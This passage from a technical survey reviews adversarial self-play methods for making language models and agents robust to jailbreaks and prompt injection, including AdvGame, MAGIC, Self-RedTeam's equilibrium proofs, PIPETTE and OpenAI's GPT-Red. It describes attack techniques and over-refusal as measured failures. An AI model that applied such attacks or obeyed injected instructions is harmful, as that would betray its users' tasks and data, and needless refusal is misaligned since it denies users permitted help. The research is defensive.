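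In Paulus and colleagues' AdvGame, the fixed attacker learned only to produce output in the right format. Training against it reduced the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks on Qwen2.5-7B from 69.6% to 16.6%, and training against an attacker that kept learning reduced it to 8.5%. The learning attacker roughly halved the remaining failures, but training against the fixed one was enough for most of the improvement. On HarmBench, the two versions had nearly the same attack success rates, at 5.1% and 4.7%.

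In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) found a different pattern. They first train the attacker on worked examples of 20 ways to rewrite a request, because an ordinary safety-trained model often refuses to write attacks. They then alternate between the two models, freezing one while training the other. The table compares this method with three simpler ones on Qwen2.5-7B.

| Training | Successful WildJailbreak attacks | Suspicious-looking harmless requests answered | XSTest harmless requests answered | AlpacaEval |
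|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests, no attacker | 12.7% | 49.6% | 99.6% | 34.5% |
| Attacker frozen after studying the examples | 12.7% | 91.6% | 81.2% | 23.5% |
| Learning attacker without the examples | 8.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% | 28.2% |
| Full method | 19.8% | 96.8% | 94.5% | 33.2% |

The full method was the easiest of the four to attack, but it kept the model useful on every measure, while each simpler version lost some usefulness. The model trained without an attacker refused half of the harmless requests that looked suspicious. The frozen and learning attackers probably produced different results because a defender can beat a frozen attacker by refusing anything that resembles its style. An attacker that learns can respond by writing harmless requests in that style, and it wins when the defender refuses them.

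MAGIC's most striking result is a fall in attack success rate from 36.5% to 2.3% on WildGuardTest, but Qwen3Guard scored responses in both training and this test. When Wen and colleagues used GPT-4o as judge and ran fresh PAIR attacks on HarmBench requests, the rate fell from 44.4% to 25.3%. The change of judge alone may not explain the smaller gain, because the second test was also harder.

### What to reward and how to judge it

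AdvGame also departs from the zero-sum rewards of Self-RedTeam. Paulus and colleagues argue that if the attacker wins whenever the defender does badly, it can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good way of declining. Their attacker instead aims to make the defender comply when the seed is harmful and steer away from the request when the seed is harmless. Gibberish achieves neither, so the attacker has to make the defender treat one kind of request as the other.

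The judge in AdvGame compares replies instead of scoring them one at a time. The attacker writes two versions of a request, and the defender writes two replies to each. The judge picks the better reply in each pair and then the better of the two attacks, and training makes each winner more likely relative to the loser. Judging which of two replies is safer may be easier than giving each a consistent score. When the judge scored replies separately, the attack success rate on WildJailbreak rose from 8.5% to 30.8%.

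AdvGame generates its training exchanges with a moving average of each model's recent weights, not with the newest weights. Without the averaging, the attack success rate was 49.5%. In these results, the averaging had a larger effect than whether the attacker learned at all. Paulus and colleagues suggest that the newest model overfits to recent changes, which makes training unstable. The averaging is somewhat like fictitious play, although it averages weights instead of moves.

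*TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains the judge as a third player. The judge learns from exchanges between the other two players, which a panel of other models labels by majority vote. It sorts replies into three kinds, and the defender gets −1 for an unsafe reply, 0 for a plain refusal, and +1 for a safe reply that offers useful guidance. Self-RedTeam does the opposite on harmful requests and rewards a refusal more than a harmless answer.

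On a test set of 3,000 replies, training raised the judge's accuracy from 48.2% to 56.2% with 4 billion weights, from 54.9% to 64.3% with 8 billion, and from 97.0% to 98.2% with 14 billion. The two smaller judges still misclassified more than a third of replies after training, while the largest had little room to improve. Tan and colleagues warn that a closed loop may amplify such errors. If the judge mistakes a dangerous answer for useful guidance, the defender learns to give more answers like it.

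### Remembering failures and starting with a strong attacker

A model that trains only on the latest attacks may forget how to handle older ones. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, address this in Safety Self-Play, which returns to one model in both roles. Their system keeps two pools, one of harmful goals for which the attacker found no good attack and one of attacks that beat the defender. It decides what to replay by giving each item a priority:

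priority = (1 − latest reward) + c · √( ln N / (n + 1) )

N is the number of items in the pool, n is how many times the system has replayed this one, and c sets how strongly the system favours items it has rarely replayed. Suppose N is 100 and c is 0.5. An attack that still beats the defender completely (reward 0) after nine replays has a priority of 1 + 0.34 = 1.34. An attack that half succeeded (reward 0.5) and has not yet been replayed has a priority of 0.5 + 1.07 = 1.57, so the system replays it first. An item leaves the pool once the model handles it well enough.

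On Qwen2.5-7B, PAIR succeeded 2.4% of the time against the full system, 5.5% without replay, and 6.9% with separate models instead of a single shared one. The last result is some evidence against using separate models. But Safety Self-Play trains only on harmful goals, and the judge gives refusals its best safety score, so nothing in the game discourages needless refusals. In a test of over-refusal, the trained model refused 25.3% of the safe prompts. That was the lowest rate among the defences compared, but the comparison doesn't include the untrained model.

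AdvGRPO, a Microsoft system described in *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026), addresses the opposite problem, an attacker too weak for the defender to learn from. Its algorithm makes several attempts at each request and rewards each attempt relative to the group's average. If every attack in a group fails equally, every reward equals the average and neither model learns. This happens easily at the start, because deflecting a weak attack is easier than inventing a good one. AdvGRPO therefore trains the attacker alone first, then switches between the two models every ten steps.

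The attacker also has several rewards, including one for eliciting harm and one for writing a coherent prompt that keeps to the objective. AdvGRPO rescales each reward separately before adding them, so that a reward that varies widely doesn't dominate the total.

A stronger attacker produced a stronger defender. WildJailbreak prompts succeeded against a 7B defender 31.7% of the time after it trained against a 7B attacker, and 21.2% of the time after it trained against a 14B one. The defender also became more cautious, answering 88.8% of suspicious-looking harmless requests instead of 95.6%. Runs of the full recipe with different random seeds varied by about five points on WildJailbreak, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Unlike in Self-RedTeam, the attacker settled on a narrow set of framings even though the defender kept changing.

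### Comparing the systems

Four of these teams trained Qwen2.5-7B and tested it on the WildJailbreak benchmark. The table gives the share of harmful prompts that succeeded before and after training. The AdvGRPO row is for the version with the 14B attacker.

| System | Source | Judge in the test | Before | After | Harmless requests answered after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | Liu and colleagues | WildGuard | 86.4% | 48.9% | 97.9% |
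| MAGIC | Wen and colleagues | Qwen3Guard | 70.1% | 19.8% | 96.8% |
| AdvGame | Paulus and colleagues | GPT-4o | 69.6% | 8.5% | 94.4% |
| AdvGRPO | Bullwinkel and colleagues | The benchmark's recommended classifier | 85.9% | 21.2% | 88.8% |

The "before" column should be the same in every row, since the untrained model is identical. It varies by almost 17 points, probably in large part because the judges use different criteria for harm, so we can't use the "after" column to rank the systems. Bullwinkel and colleagues compare their results with figures for Self-RedTeam and AdvGame from the AdvGame paper, so that comparison has the same flaw.

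Comparisons that use one judge throughout are more informative. Paulus and colleagues ran the published Self-RedTeam model through their own test and got 41.1%, against 8.5% for AdvGame. Wen and colleagues did the same and got 44.2%, against 19.8% for MAGIC. Both gaps are large, but the team that built the newer system chose the test each time, and the judge in Wen and colleagues' test had also been used to train MAGIC.

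## What the equilibrium guarantee proves

Besides reporting benchmark results for Self-RedTeam, Liu and colleagues prove that if its attacker and defender reach a Nash equilibrium, the defender answers every prompt safely. A benchmark only covers attacks already collected, so a proof about every prompt would be much more informative, but how much this proof shows depends on its assumptions.

### The theorem and its proof

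The theorem is about a simpler zero-sum game than the one Self-RedTeam trains on. An unsafe reply scores −1 and a safe one scores between 0 and 1. A plain refusal always scores 0, because it is safe but unhelpful. The defender's payoff is its average score.

The proof takes three steps:

1. The defender could refuse everything and score 0, whatever the attacker sends. At equilibrium it can't gain by switching strategy, so its payoff must already be at least 0.
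2. Suppose some prompt drew an unsafe reply. The attacker could then send that prompt every time and push the defender's payoff down to −1.
3. This would be a gain for the attacker, but at equilibrium the attacker can't gain by switching either. So no such prompt exists.

The theorem covers attacks that nobody has tried because it requires only that the attacker could switch to the dangerous prompt, even if it never did so during training.

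### What the proof assumes

The proof requires an exact equilibrium, and Liu and colleagues say they don't prove that training will reach one. A near-equilibrium gives a weaker guarantee. If neither player could gain more than 0.01 by switching strategies, the defender's payoff is at least −0.01 overall and averages at least −0.02 on every prompt. A prompt for which the only safe reply is a refusal could then get an unsafe reply at most 2% of the time.

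"No gain by switching" refers to every possible attacker. During training, Self-RedTeam's defender gave harmless replies to nearly 100% of its own attacker's prompts, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that training is heading towards the safe region. But X-Teaming's multi-turn attacks still usually succeeded against the trained models, so the trained pair was not at an equilibrium of any game that includes such attackers.

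The second step also requires an attacker that can send any prompt. Self-RedTeam's attacker only rewrites seed requests, and training penalizes it for writing very differently from the original model. It is unlikely to produce the strings of odd characters that gradient searches find, and it can't hold a conversation.

Finally, "safe" means only that the judge gave a score of 0 or more. If the judge always misses some kind of harmful answer, a defender that gives such answers can still satisfy the theorem.

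### A defender that refuses everything

*The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa et al., 2026) objects that a useless model also satisfies the theorem. A defender that refuses every prompt is in a Nash equilibrium with an attacker that sends only prompts for which no reply scores above 0. The attacker can't push the payoff below 0 because refusals always score 0, and the defender can't raise it because no other reply to these prompts scores higher.

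A second equilibrium pairs the same attacker with an ideal defender, which refuses harmful requests and gives the most helpful safe answer to everything else. The payoff is again 0 because this attacker sends only harmful requests. The game therefore provides no training signal that favors the ideal defender over the useless one.

This is correct for the game in the theorem, but Self-RedTeam's actual rewards penalise refusing a harmless prompt. The payoffs below use h = 1 for harm and r = 0.5 for refusal, the values in MAGIC, whose reward is very similar.

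| Defender | Harmful prompt | Harmless prompt | Average over an equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | h + r = 1.5 | h − r = 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Refuses harmful prompts, answers harmless ones safely | h + r = 1.5 | h + r = 1.5 | 1.5 |

If the attacker keeps every prompt in its seed's class, half the prompts are harmless. A defender that refuses everything would then gain 0.5 per round by answering the harmless ones, so it isn't at equilibrium. An attacker free to choose the class would send this defender only harmless prompts, and the defender would then gain 1.0 per round by answering. The objection holds only if every prompt the attacker sends is harmful. La Malfa and colleagues assume something close to this, because their proof keeps the attacker near a reference strategy that concentrates on prompts where refusing is the best reply. Their objection is therefore right about the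 theorem as Liu and colleagues state it, but not about the game used in Self-RedTeam.

The original proof does not hold for the actual rewards, because a refusal no longer scores 0. A small change repairs it, since refusing everything still guarantees at least h − r, or 0.5. An unsafe reply scores −1.5 on a harmful prompt and −0.5 on a harmless one, so the attacker would still gain by switching to any prompt that reliably drew one. The repaired proof holds as long as r is smaller than h. With a larger r, an unsafe reply to a harmless prompt would score more than a refusal, and the argument would fail for those prompts.

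The actual rewards support a stronger result than the theorem if some defender can sort every prompt exactly as the judge does. That defender scores 1.5, the maximum, on every prompt. The equilibrium payoff must then also be 1.5, and the attacker can't lower it with any prompt, so the equilibrium defender must refuse every harmful prompt and answer every harmless one safely.

In their appendix, Liu and colleagues instead treat the extra rewards as limits on which strategies are allowed. One of these limits is that the defender must not refuse harmless requests, but this rules out the defender that the first step of their proof relies on. They would have to use the discriminating defender in that step, and so assume that one exists.

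The equilibrium guarantee does not rule out over-refusal in a model that hasn't reached equilibrium. The Llama model whose safety training had been removed answered only 47.0% of harmless requests that looked suspicious after self-play without hidden reasoning, although the rewards penalised every such refusal.

### A best reply to every prompt

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a safe reply one time and an unsafe one the next. Wen and colleagues point out that in that case the theorem guarantees safety only on average.

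Suppose the equilibrium payoff in the theorem's game is 0, and the defender answers a certain prompt unsafely a third of the time, scoring −1, and helpfully the rest of the time, scoring 0.5. Its average score on that prompt is 1/3 × (−1) + 2/3 × 0.5 = 0. The attacker gains nothing by switching to this prompt, so the equilibrium can include a defender that fails on it a third of the time.

At a Nash equilibrium, the defender's policy can include unsafe replies only to prompts that the attacker never sends. If the attacker did send such a prompt, the defender would gain by dropping its unsafe replies. The reply to an unsent prompt doesn't affect the defender's payoff, and the equilibrium requires only that the attacker wouldn't gain by switching to that prompt.

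For MAGIC, Wen and colleagues therefore use a stricter standard from game theory, the subgame-perfect equilibrium. It requires the defender to give a best reply to every possible prompt, including those the attacker never sends. The attacker must then choose the best prompts against that defender. The safety proof notes that if the defender sometimes gave a reply that scored below the best one, it could raise its average score by always giving the best one instead. So every reply it gives must have the top score for that prompt, which is at least 0 because the defender can always refuse.

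The stricter standard also rules out the useless equilibrium if a helpful answer to a harmless prompt scores higher than a refusal. Refusing such a prompt is then not the defender's best reply, even if nobody ever sends it.

But the proof does not involve the attacker. Safety follows almost directly from the requirement that the defender give the best possible reply to every prompt, which is close to assuming that the defender is safe. The theorem precisely describes a safe defender but gives little reason to expect that training against an attacker will produce one. Wen and colleagues say that computing the exact equilibrium is generally intractable for a language model, so MAGIC's alternating training only approximates it. The defender trains only on prompts the current attacker writes, and its behaviour on all others depends on how well it generalises.

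To see how the contest developed, they tested attackers and defenders from different stages of training against each other on 320 harmful requests. The attacker improved early on and then more slowly, which they interpret as the game reaching an equilibrium. But a stalemate between two particular models is much weaker than the equilibrium in the theorem. When Wen and colleagues ran X-Teaming against their Qwen2.5-7B defender, at least one of ten attack strategies worked for 85.4% of harmful requests, compared with 94.9% before training.

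### Whether shared weights blunt the attacker

La Malfa and colleagues also object to using one network for both roles, because every update to the defender changes the attacker too. They argue that the two roles settle into agreement and the attacker stops seriously testing the defender.

Their derivation starts with the defender's objective J_D, which is its average score, and the attacker's objective J_A, which is the negative of that. Both depend on the same weights. If the defender takes a small training step of size η, the attacker's objective changes by approximately

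η · (gradient of J_A) · (gradient of J_D)

The product of the two gradients is positive when they point in broadly the same direction and negative when they point in opposite directions. La Malfa and colleagues conclude that when the gradients are aligned, improving the defender also improves the attacker.

With these definitions, however, the gradients can never be aligned. Since J_A = −J_D, their gradients are opposite, and the product of the two is negative wherever they aren't zero. Adding the two full gradients would give zero, so the network would learn nothing.

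The argument needs the gradients that training actually uses. When the network plays defender, the algorithm adjusts only the probabilities of the words in the reply. When it plays attacker, the algorithm adjusts only the probabilities of the words in the prompt. Call these two partial gradients g_D and g_A. They aren't opposites, because they concern different pieces of text. A defender step now changes the attacker's objective by

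η · (g_A · g_D − ‖g_D‖²)

The second term is the effect of facing a better defender, which would also occur with separate networks. The first term is a side effect of sharing weights. If g_D is (1, 0) and g_A is (−0.6, 0.8), then g_A · g_D is −0.6, so the attacker's objective falls by 1.6η instead of 1.0η. The extra 0.6η comes from the network getting worse at writing attacks. If g_A were (0.6, 0.8), the same step would make the network better at writing them.

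The algebra doesn't determine the sign of that term, so it can't show that sharing weights weakens the attacker. La Malfa and colleagues also note that when the defender resists an attack, the update makes the network less likely to write that attack again. But an attacker with its own weights also learns to avoid attacks that fail, so evidence against sharing has to come from experiments.

### Separate adapters on a frozen model

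As a remedy, La Malfa and colleagues propose Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play. They freeze the original model and give each role its own adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the frozen ones. Training the attacker then changes only its adapter, and the two roles affect each other only through the text they exchange. In the versions they trained, an adapter has 0.9% to 3.3% as many weights as the model. The seeds, instructions and judge are the same as in Self-RedTeam.

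Each attacker rewrote 100 harmful requests, which were sent to the original, untrained model, with GPT-5.4 as judge. The separate-adapter attackers succeeded on 35% of requests with the 3B model and 24% with the 7B model, compared with 18% and 9% for the shared-weight attackers. When each attacker faced the defender trained with the other method, the separate-adapter attackers succeeded on 17% and 18% of requests, compared with 6% for both shared-weight attackers.

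These gaps are too large to be plausibly due to chance, but weight sharing may not fully explain them. According to GPT-5.4's analysis of the results, the 3B shared-weight attacker often wrote instructions such as "make the prompt more detailed" instead of an attack. The separate-adapter attacks were also much longer, averaging 251 tokens against 90 with the 7B model, which left more room for a cover story. The two methods also differ in more than weight sharing, because Self-RedTeam retrains all of the model's weights while the new method trains only small adapters.

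A stronger attacker is useful here only if it produces a stronger defender. The table shows the share of WildJailbreak attacks that succeeded against each defender, and how many of the seven measures of refusing harmful requests each method did better on.

| Model | Untrained | Shared weights | Separate adapters | Better on the seven refusal measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 94.9% | 88.5% | 72.1% | Separate on all seven |
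| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.7% | 72.6% | 75.6% | Three each, one tie |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 84.5% | 66.1% | 70.6% | Shared on five, separate on two |

Separate adapters helped a lot with the smallest model but gave no advantage at 7B, even though the 7B attacker was still much stronger than its shared-weight counterpart. Small adapters may limit what a defender can learn, which would hide some of the benefit of a better attacker. Adapter training was also sometimes unstable, and some runs collapsed into strings of exclamation marks. By contrast, Safety Self-Play reports that its shared model resisted PAIR better than separate models did. These results suggest that sharing weights can weaken the attacker, but they don't show that it generally makes the defender less safe.

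### Harmful requests split into harmless parts

All of these theorems apply to one prompt and one reply at a time. Someone planning a phishing campaign could ask how banks word their fraud alerts, then for a polite note asking a customer to log in, then for the code of a simple login page. These ordinary requests are harmful only in combination. *Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen et al., 2026) calls this a mosaic attack and extends the game to cover it. Two of the researchers behind Self-RedTeam also worked on this paper.

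The first result proved is that a defender that sees only the current prompt can't be both perfectly safe and useful. Suppose a request for a login page completes an attack in one conversation and helps an honest web designer in another. The defender sees the same words in both, so it answers with the same probability p, and the attacker succeeds with probability at least p. Perfect safety therefore requires p = 0, which leaves the designer with no help. Remembering the last ten prompts doesn't solve the problem, because the request that revealed the attack could have come eleven prompts ago.

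The defender needs a running record of whatever matters for safety, which La Malfa and colleagues call a watchman. At each turn, the watchman marks the conversation as risky if answering now could complete something harmful, even if the defender refused everything afterwards. The defender refuses when the mark is "risky" and answers otherwise. This strategy never fails because the last request the defender answered was marked safe. That mark means no harm could follow from answering the request and then refusing everything afterwards, which is what the defender did.

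The defender must also be able to give useful answers, so the theorem assumes that whenever an honest user needs an answer, giving it is safe. This assumption is demanding because an honest user and a dishonest one can send exactly the same messages. If a web designer and a fraudster do so, the defender cannot tell them apart from the conversation, and it has to refuse both if it must never give an unsafe answer.

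A perfect watchman may also be complicated. With 20 fragments that are harmful only in combination, it has to distinguish 2²⁰ (about a million) sets of fragments it might have seen, although storing the current set takes only 20 bits. If an imperfect watchman has up to a 1% chance of missing each risky turn, its chance of failing over ten turns can reach 10%. The 1% limit has to hold for the worst possible conversation, not just on average over test examples, because an attacker can look for the rare cases that the watchman misses.

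The safety payoff in this game is −1 for a harmful conversation and 0 for any other, so a useless defender that refuses everything gets the best possible payoff and is part of an equilibrium. La Malfa and colleagues therefore consider only defenders that never fail, and look for the one that is most helpful in the worst harmless case. Under this rule, helpfulness matters only once the failure rate is zero, whereas Self-RedTeam's penalty lets a defender trade some safety for fewer refusals.

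The trained models are far from failure-free. The attacker and the defender had separate adapters, as in Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play, and were trained on multi-turn conversations. The table shows the share of held-out harmful goals on which the attacker succeeded.

| Model | Neither trained | Attacker trained | Defender trained | Harmless requests refused by the trained defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
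| Qwen3.6-35B | 17.0% | 29.0% | 7.7% | 0.3% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 63.0% | 74.3% | 48.5% | 5.8% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 7.5% | 17.3% | 4.6% | 5.0% |

Both roles improved on all three models, but Gemma's trained defender still failed on almost half of the goals. On WildJailbreak, it refused 10.6% of harmless requests, up from 0.1% before training. Successful attacks on the Qwen defender rose from 6% to 18% in one category of another test set, drugs. For Qwen and Gemma, the judge was a copy of the same untrained model, so it may share the blind spots of the models it was scoring. La Malfa and colleagues leave it to later work to build a watchman that learns.

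## How the attacker is kept strong and varied

The safety theorems for these games assume an attacker that could send any prompt. A trained attacker sends only the kinds of prompt it has learned to write, and reinforcement learning tends to reduce those to a few, which is called mode collapse. This hardly lowers the attacker's success rate, but it can make the attacker much less useful for generating training data.

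### Why attackers repeat themselves

Suppose an attacker makes six attempts to get an email agent to forward a private file. Five fail, but in the sixth the attacker tells the agent that the user's task is already finished, and this works. Training makes this approach more likely, until eventually all six attempts use it. AdvGRPO and many similar systems reward an attempt only for beating its group's average, so nothing then pushes the attacker to try another approach.

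Suppose five different tricks would fool the agent, and the attacker supplies 7,000 versions of this one. The agent learns to ignore that trick in almost any wording, but the other four still work, so a real attacker who tries all five succeeds. A hundred examples of each trick would make a much smaller dataset but would probably protect the agent better.

Attacks need to be effective as well as varied. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* notes that automated red-teamers often either repeat known strategies or produce novel attacks that don't work. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) split the task into two steps. A language model first generates many different goals, such as getting ChatGPT to explain how to steal a car, and the developers then train an attacker to achieve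 them. The varied goals stop the attacker from asking for the same thing every time, but on their own they wouldn't stop it from using one method for all of them.

### Wording, meaning and technique

Developers can reward variety only if they can measure it. The simplest measures compare wording, for instance by counting the word sequences that two attacks share. Others compare meaning by converting each attack into an embedding and counting two attacks as different if their embeddings are far apart. The RL-Hammer paper tests both kinds of reward on an attacker for prompt injection. Another system, PISmith, uses an entropy bonus, which rewards the attacker for keeping its choice of each next word uncertain.

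*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that all of these miss what matters for defence. Two planted emails, one asking for a bank transfer and the other for a confidential report, might both claim that the user's request is already complete. They share few words, and their embeddings may be far apart because account numbers and addresses dominate the comparison. But an agent that learned to recognise the trick in one would probably recognise it in the other. RL-Hammer's developers reported that their attacker earned its variety rewards by changing capital letters and wording, or by putting irrelevant text in front, while the trick stayed the same. PISmith's bonus shrinks once attacks succeed often enough, which is when the attacker has the strongest incentive to repeat itself.

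A better measure would compare techniques, meaning the ways in which attacks redirect the agent. For Self-RedTeam, GPT-4o sorted attacks into 35 known tactics, but a fixed list can't register a tactic that nobody has named. He and colleagues build their list from the attacks themselves. A small language model reads each successful attack and explains how it works, leaving out the names, sums and other details of the task. An embedding model turns the explanation into a list of numbers, x. The method then looks for 32 basic techniques, d₁ to d₃₂, that can be combined to give approximately the right x for every attack:

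x ≈ γ₁d₁ + γ₂d₂ + … + γ₃₂d₃₂, with most of the γ equal to zero

Sparse autoencoders describe a network's activity in much the same way. The sum can have several terms because one attack can combine techniques. For example, an attack can claim that the task is over and also disguise the new task as an entry on a to-do list. For a new attack, the system finds the techniques that best reconstruct it, and a larger language model rates how completely they explain it. The resulting coverage score ranges from 0, when nothing on the list explains the attack, to 1, when the list explains it fully.

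He and colleagues used the score to check whether RL-Hammer and PISmith kept finding new techniques. Every 25 training steps, they built a list from all the attacks each system had found so far and measured how well it covered ChatInject, an outside collection of attacks that imitate chat formatting. RL-Hammer's coverage levelled off at about 0.20 when it trained against the small open model Qwen3-4B, and at about 0.35 against Llama 3.1 8B. PISmith's coverage stagnated or drifted down after the first two intervals. Both systems kept finding successful attacks, but adding these to the list did little to improve its coverage of ChatInject. The exact values may be unreliable because He and colleagues haven't checked the scoring model against human judgement.

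### More attacks without more protection

To see whether this narrowness affects the defender, He et al. ran the attackers on 560 pairings from the AgentDyn benchmark, each combining a user's task with an attacker's goal. They trained an agent on every attack that worked and tested it on 40 pairings from another benchmark, AgentDojo.

They trained each agent with reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for finishing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's, and with supervised training, which had it imitate what the original agent did when there was no attack. The test used three attack methods, two of which revise each attack up to about 250 times based on the agent's responses. The table gives the number of cases, out of 40, in which the most successful method hijacked the agent. It includes PIPETTE-Red, the attacker that He and colleagues built to reward new techniques.

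| Model | Attacker that supplied the training data | Working attacks found | Hijacked after reinforcement learning | Hijacked after supervised training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | RL-Hammer | 4,282 | 11 | 6 |
| Qwen3-4B | PISmith | 7,132 | 19 | 5 |
| Qwen3-4B | PIPETTE-Red | 8,299 | 8 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RL-Hammer | 1,671 | 10 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | PISmith | 1,783 | 11 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | PIPETTE-Red | 2,112 | 4 | 2 |

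In the first two rows, PISmith found two-thirds more attacks than RL-Hammer, but training on its attacks gave a weaker defense. After reinforcement learning, attacks succeeded against the agent trained on PISmith's data in 19 of 40 cases, compared with 11 for the agent trained on RL-Hammer's. With so few cases, a gap that wide would occur by chance roughly one time in ten. PISmith's data also did worse in both Llama comparisons, but only by one and two cases, and it did better by one case when Qwen3-4B had supervised training.

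Part of the gap could also come from differences in how many tasks the agents completed. With no attack present, the Qwen agent trained by reinforcement learning on RL-Hammer's attacks completed 54.6% of ordinary tasks, and the one trained on PISmith's completed 60.8%. An agent that gives up more often is harder to hijack. Still, the comparison shows that thousands of extra attacks brought no visible benefit, which is hard to explain if the defender learns something new from every new attack.

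The sample is small because each adaptive method may need around 250 full runs of the agent for a single case. Testing all 420 AgentDojo pairings could take up to 209,160 runs per defence. He and colleagues instead chose ten cases from each of four areas (banking, travel, office work and the chat service Slack), picking ones in which simple attacks had already fooled the undefended Qwen3-4B. The results are therefore a stress test on cases known to be vulnerable, and they don't estimate how often an attack would succeed in general.

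### Rewarding new techniques

PIPETTE-Red turns the coverage score into a reward:

novelty reward = success × (1 − coverage)

Success is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it doesn't. A working attack that the list covers completely earns no novelty reward, while one with a coverage of 0.25 earns 0.75. A failed attack earns nothing, however original it is, so the attacker can't get the reward by writing nonsense.

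The attacker also gets its usual reward for succeeding. As in AdvGRPO, the algorithm rescales each reward separately before adding them. The novelty reward has half weight. When all six attempts in a group succeed, their novelty rewards can still differ, so training continues to favour the less familiar attempts.

The list of techniques has to grow as the attacker learns new ones. If the list never changed, the attacker could find a missing technique and repeat it forever. If the system rebuilt the list from only the latest attacks, the attacker could return to an old technique as soon as it dropped off, and training could cycle through the same techniques. PIPETTE-Red updates the list every 25 steps, keeping the old explanations and adding only new ones that the existing list covers poorly.

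Genetic search, one of the adaptive methods in the test, uses a different archive, a grid in which each cell holds the best attack of a particular kind. A strong attack can't replace a weaker one of another kind, so the search can build on both.

By the end of training, PIPETTE-Red's list covered the ChatInject attacks better than its rivals' lists did, at about 0.60 for Qwen3-4B and 0.77 for Llama. Its data also produced the fewest hijacks in all four comparisons in the table. This result is more consistent than the contrast between PISmith and RL-Hammer, but the novelty reward may not fully explain it. PIPETTE-Red also found the most attacks, and it trained on twelve pairings per step while the other two trained on four. Training on more tasks could itself have made its attacks more varied.

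### Turning varied attacks into a useful agent

Training on varied attacks can still make an agent worse at ordinary tasks. After supervised training on PIPETTE-Red's attacks, Llama fell for only two of the 40 attacks, but the share of ordinary tasks it completed dropped from 40.2% to 29.9%. Reinforcement learning lowered it less, to 35.1%. He et al. attribute part of the drop to giving the agent a single score for a whole task. An agent that ignores an injection but stops halfway gets the same zero as one that obeys the attacker, and the score doesn't show which step went wrong.

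Their own defender training, PIPETTE-Blue, adds two things. The agent learns to check in its reasoning whether the latest tool result contains an instruction, and whether each action it plans serves the user's task. It also gets a reward for each token (a word or piece of a word) that it writes:

token reward = log( probability if told to ignore the injection / probability if told to obey it )

The developers can compute this during training because they know exactly where the injection is. Suppose the agent would write a certain token with probability 0.4 when told to ignore the injection and 0.1 when told to obey it. The reward for that token is log(0.4/0.1), or about 1.4. If the probabilities were reversed, it would be about −1.4. The algorithm subtracts the average reward, caps extreme values, and adds a small fraction of the result to the score for the whole task.

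On Qwen3-4B, most of the gain in robustness came from the ordinary whole-task reward, which cut the success rate of ChatInject attacks from 46.2% to 3.6%. The two additions lowered it further to 1.4%, but they mainly improved usefulness. The agent completed 65.0% of ordinary tasks with them and 59.8% without them, compared with 61.9% for the untrained model.

The complete system also worked on larger models. Genetic search hijacked OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B in 37 of the 40 cases before training and in 4 afterwards. For Qwen3.6-27B, the count fell from 28 to 2, while a version hardened by a competing method, SecOPD, was hijacked in 12. The trained Qwen model completed 92.8% of ordinary tasks, down from 93.8%, and 90% of its users' tasks under the genetic attacks, down from 97.5%.

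These attacks came from a model with only 4 billion parameters, so a stronger attacker might do much better. AgentDyn also extends AgentDojo and shares tools and some attacker goals with it, so the test is less new to the agent than the use of two benchmarks suggests. PIPETTE-Red attacks only the original agent, and He and colleagues concede that a single pass can't find weaknesses that appear only after the agent has been hardened.

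### GPT-Red

By 2026, companies commonly trained agents on the output of automated attackers. He and colleagues cite Google's work on Gemini as one example. *Lessons from Defending Gemini against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google ran an automated attacker against the model, collected the injections that worked and trained the model on them. Wallace and colleagues group that work with earlier efforts that either prompted an existing model to write attacks or trained an attacker on narrow goals in a few settings. With GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, they set out to train one attacker on a very wide range of settings.

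To get enough settings, they converted tasks that OpenAI already used to train its models. For example, if an agent has to make slides from market reports, the system pauses the agent just before it reads a report, lets the attacker edit that file, and then resumes the agent. Almost any task in which an agent reads outside material can be converted this way, so the supply of settings grows with OpenAI's ordinary training data. The converted tasks include web research, email and calendars, programming, and tools defined by outside developers.

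The attacker may change only what a real outsider could plausibly control. It can edit a single tool result or a few unimportant files, but not the user's instruction files. It usually sees the user's latest message and the original text it will alter. Some settings also limit an attack's length or require it to match the tool's format. Without such limits, the attacker could win by rewriting parts of the task that no outsider can reach, and the defender would be training against impossible attacks.

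Like the attacker OpenAI built for Atlas, GPT-Red can test and revise draft attacks before committing to one. It receives a record of what the defender did, comments from judge models, and often the probabilities the defender assigned to its words. It can also write programs that test many variants at once. In one exercise, it narrowed down a secret PIN by searching systematically.

These queries help even an attacker with no special training. Wallace and colleagues found that an ordinary prompted model succeeded more often when it could revise one attack after each of the defender's replies than when it used the same number of calls for independent attempts.

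One round of training has seven steps:

1. The system picks a task, its files and one of the defenders.
2. It picks the place where the attack will go and gives the attacker a goal, such as sending a secret key to an outside server.
3. The attacker tests drafts on the defender and submits a final attack. The system discards the trial runs.
4. Automatic checks look for broken rules. An invalid attack earns a reward of 0.
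5. The system inserts the attack, and the defender resumes its task from that point.
6. Judges, which may be programs or models, score the attacker on whether it achieved its goal and the defender on whether it resisted and finished the task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and its training took roughly as much computation as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model. Wallace and colleagues call it the largest documented safety training run. They mixed in ordinary training tasks so that the attacker wouldn't lose general skills such as following instructions.

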